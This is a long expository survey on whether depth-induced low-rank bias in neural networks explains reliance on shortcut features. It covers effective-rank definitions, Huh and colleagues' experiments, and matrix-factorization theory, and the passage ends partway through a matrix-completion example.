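# Low-rank bias in neural networks and whether simple networks learn shortcut features

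## What shortcut features and effective rank are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network labels most of a set of examples correctly. Usually many settings of the weights fit these examples, and the one that training reaches determines how the network behaves on new examples.

Researchers have described two patterns in trained neural networks. Deep networks tend to learn internal representations of low effective rank, which means, roughly, that a few directions carry most of the variation. Networks of many kinds also tend to use the easiest feature that predicts the label and ignore harder ones, even when the harder ones would predict it as well or better. Both are called "simplicity bias", which suggests that low rank explains the reliance on easy features. Whether it does is a separate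 question from whether shallow, linear or very small networks show either pattern.

### Shortcut features and core features

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", at 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. A few photographs are weak evidence, so the main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. The team trained a network on pictures from ten locations. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping every picture to a box around the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, so the scenery contributed to the errors, but the network still did worse at the new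 locations.

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. In the cow example, grass is a shortcut feature. The animal's shape is the core feature, which defines the label and predicts it even when conditions change.

Backgrounds still mislead some much larger models, though less uniformly than the cow story suggests. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on 33 kinds of object, each edited into 20 backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average, but by more than 50 for a few kinds of object and hardly at all for some others. On ordinary photographs, however, they traced only about 9% of CLIP's errors to the background, compared with 47% to confusion between similar-looking classes.

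Texture is another popular example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture of a cat with elephant skin, which standard networks label an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this example in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. A standard image network kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

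A toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues avoids these complications. They trained a small fully connected network (one in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before) to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to random guessing on images that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions. A rule based on position and a rule based on shape gave the same answers on the training images, so training did not penalize the network for using position. The position rule is also extremely easy to implement. A classifier with no hidden layers could do it by adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two.

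Formal definitions vary, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information once the system is in use. This definition excludes position in the star-and-moon problem, a textbook shortcut, because shape already determines the label completely and position adds nothing. The looser definition given above covers shortcuts whether or not they add information to the core feature, which is useful because many controlled experiments offer the network two features that each predict the label perfectly.

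A shortcut feature can exist in the data without any model using it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for cases where a model does use it. Here "shortcut feature" means the property in the data, and "reliance" means its use by a model. To measure reliance, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, randomly swap one feature between test examples, leave the rest unchanged, and call the resulting accuracy the randomized accuracy for that feature. In a balanced two-class task, if accuracy falls to 50%, the model does no better than chance with the other features alone. If accuracy doesn't fall, this suggests that the model ignored the swapped feature. Shah and colleagues also check the model's raw scores, since a small influence might not change accuracy.

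### Layers, embeddings and rank

A network takes its input as a vector, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, so that every entry of the result is a weighted sum of the old entries. An activation function then changes each entry separately. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. With activation function ψ and three weight matrices, the whole computation is

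output = W₃ ψ(W₂ ψ(W₁ x)).

Without ψ, the network is linear, because the three matrices multiply out to a single matrix, W₃W₂W₁. Extra layers do not let it compute anything that one matrix could not, but they can change which matrix training produces.

The network in the formula has three weight matrices but only two hidden layers, and authors differ over which to count. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) counts matrices. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls one architecture "2-layer" in its theory and "single-hidden-layer" in its conclusion. From here on, depth means the number of weight matrices, so a network of depth two has one hidden layer.

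The embedding of an input is the vector that the network has computed just before the last weight matrix. To see how a network arranges its inputs, one can compare their embeddings in pairs and write the results in a table, the Gram matrix. Huh and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose a network gives two different stars the embedding (1, 0) and a moon the embedding (0, 1). The Gram matrix is then

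| | Star A | Star B | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Star B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which multiplying by it stretches space in different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. This table has singular values 2, 1 and 0, so its rank is two, and the embeddings of the three inputs span only two dimensions.

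### Effective rank, and why published values do not match

Rank is a poor measure in practice, because noise keeps the small singular values from ever being exactly zero. A matrix with singular values 100, 0.001 and 0.001 has rank three and behaves almost exactly like a matrix of rank one. Effective rank replaces the count with a continuous quantity. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in 2007, and *Effective Rank Analysis and Regularization for Enhanced 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2024) sets out their recipe. Divide each singular value σᵢ by the sum of them all, to get shares pᵢ that add up to one. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread:

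H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Then take the exponential, e^H. With k equal singular values and the rest zero, the result is exactly k.

For example, the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the entropy of these shares is 1.21 with natural logarithms. Huh and colleagues call this entropy the effective rank. Roy and Vetterli exponentiate it, which gives 3.36. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) square the singular values before taking shares, which gives the large ones more weight, and then exponentiate the entropy. The effective rank is then 2.28.

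| Singular values | Entropy only (Huh and colleagues) | Exponential of the entropy | Squared first, then exponential (Morwani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.21 | 3.36 | 2.28 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So an effective rank of 1.5 corresponds to about four and a half equal directions in one paper and to fewer than two in another. Dropping the exponential is harmless within a single study because it never changes which of two matrices has the higher effective rank, but squaring the values can change this. In the first two rows of the table, the matrix with values 4, 2, 1, 1 has the higher effective rank without squaring and the lower one with it.

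The papers also apply their formulas to different matrices, Morwani and colleagues to the first weight matrix and Huh and colleagues to the Gram matrix of the embeddings, which are scaled to equal length. The singular values of this Gram matrix are already the squares of those of the scaled embeddings. If the scaled embeddings had singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, Huh and colleagues' method would therefore give 0.82, not 1.21.

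Other formulas are also called effective rank. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists several, including the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square) and the nuclear rank (the same without squares). For the worked example these are 1.38 and 2. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out that, for a family of such measures, all of them equal the true rank when the nonzero singular values are equal. They differ only when those values are uneven, as they are in nearly every matrix that training produces. A trend within one paper can still be meaningful, but the absolute numbers can't be compared across papers.

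### What "simple" measures

Shah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the notion of simplicity in this literature was vague. There are now precise versions, but they are versions of different things:

- Low-rank embeddings. This is Huh and colleagues' measure, and they say explicitly that they make no claim about the simplicity of the function the network computes.
- Low-rank weights. If the first weight matrix has low effective rank, the first layer passes on mostly a few directions of the input.
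- Dependence on few input directions. Morwani and colleagues split each input into a part that lies along a few chosen directions and a remainder, then combine the first part of one example with the remainder of another. If the output stays close to what it was for the first example, the model depends only on the chosen directions. Their definition of simplicity bias adds a further condition, that a separate model can reach high accuracy from the remainder alone. Otherwise the model would have ignored nothing useful.
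- Few linear pieces in the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one label to the other. Shah and colleagues rank features by the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary needs in order to classify as well as that feature allows.
- Short description length. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) write out a function's answers as a string and compute its Lempel-Ziv complexity, roughly how well the string compresses. Functions that random weights produce often turn out to have low complexity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the cost of describing the rule to the cost of describing the labels given the rule, so which feature counts as the better bargain depends on the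 amount of data.

These measures can disagree. If positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands along a single input coordinate, a classifier that uses that coordinate depends on only one input direction, the minimum possible, but its boundary needs six pieces. A network can also depend on few input directions without having low-rank weights. Morwani and colleagues found networks whose first weight matrix kept a high effective rank throughout training while their outputs depended on only a few input directions.

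### What a "simple network" is

"Simple network" has at least three meanings. A shallow network has few layers but can be very wide, and a wide enough network with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation can approximate a very large range of functions. A linear network has no activation function but can have any number of layers. A low-capacity network is too small or too restricted to learn the core feature of its task, so whether a network counts as low-capacity depends partly on the task. For example, a linear classifier can't learn the seven-band feature, but it can easily learn a feature that requires only a single straight boundary.

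The last meaning needs separate treatment because if a network cannot represent the core feature, its use of the shortcut is not evidence of a bias toward simple features. Simplicity bias in the interesting sense concerns networks that could have learned the core feature but did not.

How training starts matters as well as architecture. In the rich regime, usually with small initial weights, the hidden units change substantially and come to respond to features of the data. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values. The network then learns no new features and behaves like a kernel method, a classical technique that classifies inputs using a fixed measure of similarity between them. The high-rank weights that Morwani and colleagues observed came from lazy training, as expected, because weights that barely move keep most of their initial randomness. However,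 Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that the scale of the initial weights could strongly affect the final network or hardly matter, depending on the optimizer, the learning rate and the regularization (any pressure that keeps the weights small).

### Three questions to keep apart

Simple networks can sometimes learn shortcuts, as the corner-brightness rule for stars and moons shows. One example is enough to establish that a given kind of network can learn a shortcut.

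When a shortcut feature and a core feature each carry some information about the label, the statistically best classifier may use both, so a network's reliance on the shortcut is not in itself a mistake. To measure whether the network relies on the shortcut more than the data justify, Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance from the network's. They also separate a feature's predictivity, which is how often it alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. A preference that predictivity cannot explain indicates a bias.

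When a network has low effective rank and also over-relies on a shortcut, the low rank may not be the cause, because a third factor could produce both. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the rank while holding the data and architecture fixed, and see whether reliance on the shortcut changed.

Huh and colleagues' main finding is that effective rank falls as layers are added, so shallow networks have higher effective rank than deep ones. If low rank did drive shortcut learning, we might guess, but could not conclude, that shallow networks are less prone to shortcuts. The finding does not establish how low the rank must go before a network loses a feature it needs, or whether any shallow network's rank is that low.

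A low-rank embedding also doesn't show which feature produced it. Suppose one network classifies stars and moons by shape and another by position, and each maps all the images it classifies as stars to one vector and all those it classifies as moons to the opposite vector. On the training images, the two networks have identical Gram matrices of rank one, and so the same effective rank, even though the first has learned the core feature and the second has learned the shortcut. Swapping the positions of the stars and moons would distinguish the networks, because only the second would change its classifications.

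## Experiments in which effective rank fell as layers were added

Most of the evidence that deeper networks have lower-rank embeddings comes from Huh and colleagues, who released their paper in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023. Many of their experiments use linear networks because extra layers don't let a linear network compute any new functions. Any difference between the embeddings of shallow and deep linear networks must therefore come from how the layers divide up the function or from how training searches through the weights. With ReLU networks, a difference might arise only because the deeper network can compute more functions.

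### Random networks

Huh and colleagues first tested untrained networks with between 1 and 16 layers, all 32 units wide. For each depth, they drew 4,096 sets of random weights and computed the effective rank of the Gram matrix for 256 random inputs. The whole distribution of effective ranks moved down as they added layers, with little overlap between one depth and the next. This happened with both normally and uniformly distributed weights, with and without ReLU.

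In the linear case, adding layers makes the singular values of the product matrix more uneven, so a few of them dominate and the effective rank falls. The strict rank stays at 32, because a random square matrix almost always has full rank, and so does a product of sixteen of them. The rule that a product of matrices cannot have higher rank than any of its factors therefore doesn't explain the fall.

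The paper proves that for a linear network with normally distributed random weights, adding a layer never raises the effective rank of the multiplied-out matrix, in the limit of infinite width. The infinite-width assumption matters least, since the singular values of products of 32-by-32 matrices already followed the predicted curve closely. The theorem covers only networks without activation functions and with independent, random weights, which trained networks don't have. It also doesn't give the size of the change.

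### Trained networks

Training could in principle undo the effect. Huh and colleagues tested this mostly with a regression task. A hidden matrix turns each input vector into a target vector, and the network has to reproduce the targets. They call the rank of the hidden matrix the task rank. There were fewer examples than weights, so many solutions fitted the training data perfectly.

In one experiment, networks of depth 1 to 16 were trained until the training error reached zero. Their effective ranks moved toward the task's effective rank, but deeper networks still ended with lower ranks. Networks of depth 4 and 8 did better on held-out data than shallower or deeper ones.

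Whether the bias helped depended on the task. Deeper networks generalized better when the hidden 32-by-32 matrix had rank 4, but shallower networks did better when it had rank 30. This is consistent with depth pushing networks toward low rank regardless of the rank the task requires.

The choice of activation function made little difference to the trend. Effective rank fell as depth increased from 2 to 16, both in linear networks and in networks with each of six activation functions, including tanh, ReLU and a sine wave. Sorting the Gram matrices to put similar inputs side by side revealed clear blocks for the deeper networks, which means these networks gave whole groups of inputs nearly the same embedding.

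Gradient descent is a natural suspect, because earlier theory had already linked it to low-rank solutions in linear networks. Huh and colleagues therefore trained linear networks of depth 1 to 8 with six search methods:

- three standard gradient methods (SGD, Nesterov momentum and Adam)
- L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the error
- CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that uses no gradients
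- random search, which drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best

Deeper networks had lower effective rank under every method. The CMA-ES result is the most informative, because those networks reached zero training error without gradients. Random search never reached zero error, so its result adds little to the earlier result from untrained networks.

Deep networks begin training at low effective rank, which might also explain why they end there. Huh and colleagues tested this with a hidden matrix of rank 24 and linear networks of up to 32 layers, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. In one version, every network started from the usual random weights. In the other, the shallower networks started from weights with the same low-rank distribution as the product of the 32-layer network's weight matrices. The shallower networks still ended at higher effective rank than the deeper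 ones, so a low-rank start is not enough to keep a shallow network at low rank, at least in this task.

Their summary, that deep networks are "insensitive to initialization", is too broad. Das and colleagues trained nine-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the scale of the initial weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, even though all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged. With Adam the gap was 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned SGD recipe it disappeared. These results do not contradict the low-rank test, because Das and colleagues did not vary the rank of the weights and they measured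 accuracy. But the results make it risky to generalize from one regression task and one training method.

### The parameter-volume conjecture

Huh and colleagues propose an explanation that does not depend on the training method. They conjecture that as a network gets deeper, a larger share of its possible weight settings produces low-rank embeddings, so training is more likely to end at one of those settings. They present this as a complement to the theories about gradient descent.

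The experiments on random networks support the claim about shares of parameter space fairly directly, since drawing weights at random is a way to measure volume. The inference from volume to what training finds is weaker, because training follows a particular path from a particular starting point and could regularly reach solutions that random draws almost never hit.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) examined this step mathematically. They compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which repeatedly draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. Guess and check has no training path, so its results depend only on volume. The task was again to recover a hidden low-rank matrix, this time from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries.

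Depth and width had opposite effects. When Alexander and colleagues held the width fixed and added layers to a linear network, the product of its random weight matrices approached a rank-one matrix. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, a random draw that fits the measurements is likely to be close to it everywhere. They proved that the probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. When they held the depth fixed and widened the network, the entries of the product became independent random numbers. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the matrix, and guess and check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data.

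Gradient descent, by contrast, did well in their linear experiments at every width and depth. The experiments were tiny, with 5-by-5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, but an earlier theorem guarantees the same result for linear networks of depth two under certain conditions. So the conjecture holds up for networks that are deep relative to their width, at least when they are linear. Volume cannot explain the result for wide, shallow networks, where gradient descent can still find a low-rank solution when the task has one, even if such solutions take up almost none of the weight space.

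Alexander and colleagues describe mixed evidence from ordinary networks. Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalized about as well as gradient descent. But Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in that experiment, and in their own tests guess and check did worse, especially in wide networks.

Solutions with a large volume do not always have low rank. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, studied a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, on addition modulo 67. They compared an ordinarily trained model with one sampled from the region of weight space with the largest volume for its training error. Both had perfect test accuracy and the same overall weight size. In one of the attention matrices, the effective rank (with the exponential) was 2.2 for the trained model and 96.8 for the sampled one, and the other attention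 and feedforward matrices differed in the same direction. In their model, the low rank came from ordinary training rather than from volume. This does not contradict the conjecture, which is about how the rank of embeddings changes with depth, because Zhang and colleagues measured weights at a single depth.

### Random networks and simple functions

An older argument also relies on counting weight settings, but groups them by the function the network computes rather than by how it arranges its embeddings. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a small ReLU network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled as many as ten billion random sets of weights and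 counted how often each function appeared.

The frequencies varied enormously, and all the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that their lists of answers compress well. The pattern fitted an upper bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the probability by the same factor. They also found that two variants of SGD reached individual functions about as often as random sampling would predict, which supports the step from volume to training in this one small network.

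Their account gives no special role to depth. They expected that once a network can express nearly all the functions, adding parameters would hardly change the bias. A later paper from the same group, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a case where depth may work against simplicity. Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks, because larger initial weights push these into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. (In ReLU networks, the size of the initial weights hardly affected the bias.)

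With larger weights, the preference for simple functions weakened, and the trained networks generalized worse when the target was simple. Even in the most chaotic network tested, each of the simplest functions was about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity, so the complex functions were still more likely in total. On two standard image datasets, adding layers to tanh networks also made them more chaotic and made them generalize worse.

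This need not contradict "deeper is simpler", because the two groups measured different things. If a network gives all inputs with one label the same embedding and all the others its opposite, as in the star-and-moon example, the Gram matrix has rank one even when the labels are random and the function is about as complex as a function can be. Conversely, a network with high-rank embeddings computes the simplest possible function if its last layer ignores them and always outputs "yes". The difference in weight scale may matter too. In a chaotic network, distinct inputs end up with dissimilar embeddings, which should raise the effective rank. The fall in rank that Huh and colleagues saw in tanh networks might therefore disappear with much larger initial weights, but neither group tested this.

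### Adding linear layers to image classifiers

Huh and colleagues tested the effect of depth on real images by adding layers that did not expand the set of functions the network could compute. They replaced each weight matrix with a product of several matrices, with no activation functions between them. After training, one can multiply out each product to recover a network of the original size. They kept the inner matrices wide enough that they did not force the product to have low rank.

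They tried this on a network with six layers and two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They also trained the original network with various penalties, including one on effective rank itself and an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding up their absolute values. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Version of the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
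|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Each matrix split into 2 | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| Each matrix split into 4 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Each matrix split into 8 | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Original, with L1 penalty | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Original, with effective-rank penalty | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| Each matrix split into 2, with L1 penalty | 89.7 | 63.3 |

The largest gain on CIFAR-100 without a penalty was 6.5 points, from splitting each matrix into four. (The paper's text gives gains of 6.3 and 2.8 points for the fourfold split, but in its tables those figures belong to the twofold split with the L1 penalty.) The accuracies are the best reached on the test set at any point in training, so they are all somewhat inflated, but the differences between them are much larger than the variation between runs, which was under 0.3 points.

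The expanded network did learn lower-rank embeddings on CIFAR-100, but it is less clear that the lower rank caused its better accuracy. Penalizing effective rank directly raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and not at all on CIFAR-10, far less than the extra layers did. Huh and colleagues suggest that the extra layers combine two biases, one from gradient descent and one from the way the network is built, and that a penalty on rank does not reproduce both. If so, the extra layers change more than the rank, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of low rank.

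The gains were smaller on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. Splitting each matrix in two raised the accuracy of the eight-layer AlexNet from 57.3% to 59.1%. The gain was 0.9 points for the ten-layer ResNet10 and 0.4 for ResNet18. ResNet34 showed no gain, and one passage describes the expanded versions of ResNet34 and larger networks as worse than the originals.

Huh and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they thought networks that are already deep would benefit less from a further push toward low rank. However, AlexNet differs from the ResNets in more than depth. ResNets also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a separate test on linear networks with residual connections, they found that effective rank stopped falling after about eight layers. Most of today's very deep networks have such connections, so their embeddings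 may not keep losing rank as more layers are added.

### Whether very deep networks simply fail to train

The deepest networks may have low-rank embeddings because they never finished learning, and the paper contains some evidence for this. In its opening experiment, ReLU networks had to learn linear functions of different ranks. Shallow networks fitted the training data perfectly, but the error grew with both depth and task rank. The error also rose for the deepest linear networks in the rank-24 task. These linear networks could represent the solution, since their layers can multiply out to any matrix of the right size, so the training process must have failed to find it.

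Huh and colleagues reply that they searched hard for better settings, varying the learning rate, the momentum and the learning-rate schedule. The training error of a 16-layer linear network still stalled at about 0.08, no matter how long they trained it. They concede that a better optimizer might exist, but argue that the low-rank bias is itself why these networks cannot fit high-rank data.

The better answer comes from experiments in which every network fitted the training data, because unfinished training cannot explain the differences there. With task ranks of 4 and 16, networks of all depths reached zero training error but still differed in effective rank and test error. The comparison of search methods also used networks that fitted the data perfectly, except for those found by random search.

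In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) ran 4,084 small regression experiments modelled on those of Huh and colleagues, with many combinations of depth, task rank, activation function and optimizer. At intervals during training, they recorded the lowest stable rank (a measure related to effective rank) of any layer. They sorted the runs into four groups and counted how many in each reached a training error below 0.001.

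| What happened to the rank | Share of runs | Runs that trained successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 43% | 35% |
| Fell, then recovered | 5% | 83% |
| Stayed low, but above one | 26% | 41% |
| Stuck at one | 27% | 0.9% |

Almost all the runs stuck at rank one were failures. Most had already collapsed when Gowda and Mittal took their first measurement, after one epoch, so the collapse was not a late result of poor training. The networks more likely began with nearly identical representations for all inputs and had little to learn from. Collapse was more common in deeper networks and rarer in those with residual connections. Averaging results over deep networks could therefore make this failure look like a preference for simple solutions.

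Low rank still doesn't necessarily mean failure. Runs whose rank stayed low without collapsing succeeded slightly more often than runs whose rank stayed high, though the order reversed once Gowda and Mittal adjusted for architecture, optimizer and task. The 27% is not an estimate of a typical failure rate, because the experiments deliberately included poor settings, and plain SGD did far worse than Adam. Because the groups depend partly on the rank at the end of training, the table cannot show that recovering from a collapse causes success.

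The objection therefore holds for some of the deepest networks but not for the general trend. The most reliable evidence for that trend comes from linear networks of up to eight layers that fitted their data completely, where effective rank still fell with depth.

### What this leaves open about shortcuts

None of these experiments tested whether a network relies on a shortcut feature or a core feature. The regression tasks had only one hidden matrix to recover. In the image tasks, the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so relying on backgrounds would not have lowered a network's test accuracy. The improved accuracies that Huh and colleagues report could therefore have come with either more or less use of shortcuts.

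In the regression experiments, the low-rank bias hurt performance when the task needed many directions and the network was deep. By analogy, the bias could favour a shortcut if the core feature took up more directions of the embedding than the shortcut did. This need not happen in a two-class problem, because a network can compress even a complicated feature into a single direction by the last layer. In networks with only one or two layers, where depth has the least effect, any low rank would need another cause.

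An experimenter could split a network's weight matrices into linear products to lower their rank, then test whether the network's reliance on a shortcut changes. Because the extra layers also change the course of training, the experiment would need a comparison with networks whose rank was lowered in another way, such as by a penalty.

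## Why multiplying weight matrices favours low rank, and where ReLU networks differ

Splitting a linear network's weight matrix into a product changes how fast training moves in different directions. Theorists usually study this through matrix factorization, where a learner sees some entries of a hidden matrix and has to fill in the rest. Its answer is a product of N matrices, W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁, which is equivalent to a linear network of depth N. Gradient descent adjusts all the matrices until their product matches the visible entries. The matrices are large enough for the product to have full rank, so any preference for low rank must come from the training.

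### How fast each singular value grows

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how each singular value s of the product changes during training:

ds/dt = N · s^(2 − 2/N) · g.

Here g is the pull of the data on s, meaning how quickly the error would fall if s grew and nothing else changed.

The formula is easiest to derive when every matrix is a single number. Suppose N equal numbers multiply to s, so each is s^(1/N). A small change in one number changes the product by that amount times the product of the other N − 1 numbers, which is s^(1 − 1/N). Gradient descent therefore moves each number at speed g · s^(1 − 1/N), which changes the product at speed g · s^(2 − 2/N). Adding the N contributions gives the formula.

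With one matrix the exponent is zero, so a singular value's growth doesn't depend on its size, whereas with two matrices growth is proportional to size. The second column of the table compares growth at s = 0.1 and s = 0.01 when the data pull equally hard on both. The third column gives the size of the smaller of two singular values when the larger reaches 1, if both start at 0.001 and the data always pull twice as hard on one as on the other.

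| Matrices (N) | Growth of 0.1 relative to 0.01 | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times as fast | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 times | 0.032 |
| 3 | 22 times | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 32 times | 0.0038 |

The low-rank bias is absent with one matrix, present with two and stronger with more. With three or more matrices, the weaker singular value is bounded however large the other becomes. In this example with N = 3, it can never exceed 0.008.

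The derivation assumes infinitely small training steps and starting weights that are balanced between neighbouring matrices. The weights are approximately balanced when they all start near zero. Small starting weights also matter because a singular value that starts out large can grow quickly from the beginning. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) showed that with two matrices, the starting weights have to be extremely small for training to favour low rank reliably, and that adding more matrices relaxes this requirement.

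Arora and colleagues' experiments fit the equation. They trained on a random 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 with 2,000 visible entries, and on a table of film ratings. On both, greater depth made small singular values move more slowly and large ones faster. When few entries were visible, products of three or four matrices also recovered hidden low-rank matrices much more accurately than products of two. But the benefit levelled off quickly, and in one comparison three and four matrices gave indistinguishable results.

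The equation explains much less about the simplest shortcut problems. A linear classifier for two classes needs only one output, so its product matrix is a single row. That row has only one singular value, so no singular value can outgrow another, and its rank is one whether it puts its weight on the shortcut feature, the core feature or both. Arora and colleagues note that earlier studies of such classifiers found the same solution at every depth, the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

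### Weight decay has a similar effect

Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squares of all the weights. In a linear network, this also turns into a preference about the singular values of the product. The cheapest way to write 16 as a product of two numbers is 4 × 4, whose squares add up to 32, whereas the squares of 2 and 8 add up to 68. In general the cheapest way to make s from N numbers is to use N copies of s^(1/N), at a cost of N · s^(2/N). The same holds for matrices, one singular value at a time. The formula in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) is equivalent to

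smallest possible sum of squared weights = N · Σ sᵢ^(2/N).

With two matrices, the sum on the right is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. As N grows, the exponent approaches zero and each nonzero singular value contributes nearly 1, so the sum approaches the rank, as *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

Two matrices might fit the data equally well, one with singular values 2 and 0 and the other with 1.41 and 1.41. Weight decay on a single matrix favours neither, because the squares of the singular values add up to 4 in both cases.

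| Matrices (N) | Σ s^(2/N) for (2, 0) | Σ s^(2/N) for (1.41, 1.41) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.38 |
| 8 | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 |

Whether the low-rank matrix has the smaller penalty depends on how many matrices are multiplied. Singular values of 2 and 0 give a larger penalty than 1 and 1 with one matrix, the same penalty with two, and a smaller penalty with three or more. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) adds that with more than two matrices the penalty is no longer convex, so training can get stuck at a solution that does not have the lowest penalty.

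Part of this still holds when the network contains one ReLU layer. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) studied such networks with varying numbers of linear layers, trained with weight decay. With more linear layers, the learned function became closer to constant in all but a few input directions. Dependence on few input directions is one of the meanings of "simple" given earlier, so here low rank does affect what the network responds to. The result does not establish whether the remaining directions belong to a shortcut.

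### Whether training minimizes a norm or the rank

Without weight decay, it is harder to say exactly what gradient descent implicitly minimises. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, proposed the nuclear norm. They reconstructed 50-by-50 symmetric matrices of rank two from 300 measurements, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent on two factors recovered the matrices well when it started near zero and took small steps, and its solutions had close to the lowest possible nuclear norm. They conjectured that gradient descent always reaches the minimum nuclear norm in the limit of tiny steps and starting weights, but proved it only for measurement matrices that commute (for which the order of multiplication doesn't matter).

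With many measurements, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm usually also has the lowest rank, so such experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Arora and colleagues therefore tested cases with few observed entries. The trained factorizations had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the gap was larger with three matrices than with two.

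Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a tiny problem in which the two explanations make opposite predictions. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are visible and the fourth, x, is missing:

| | |
|---|---|
| x | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

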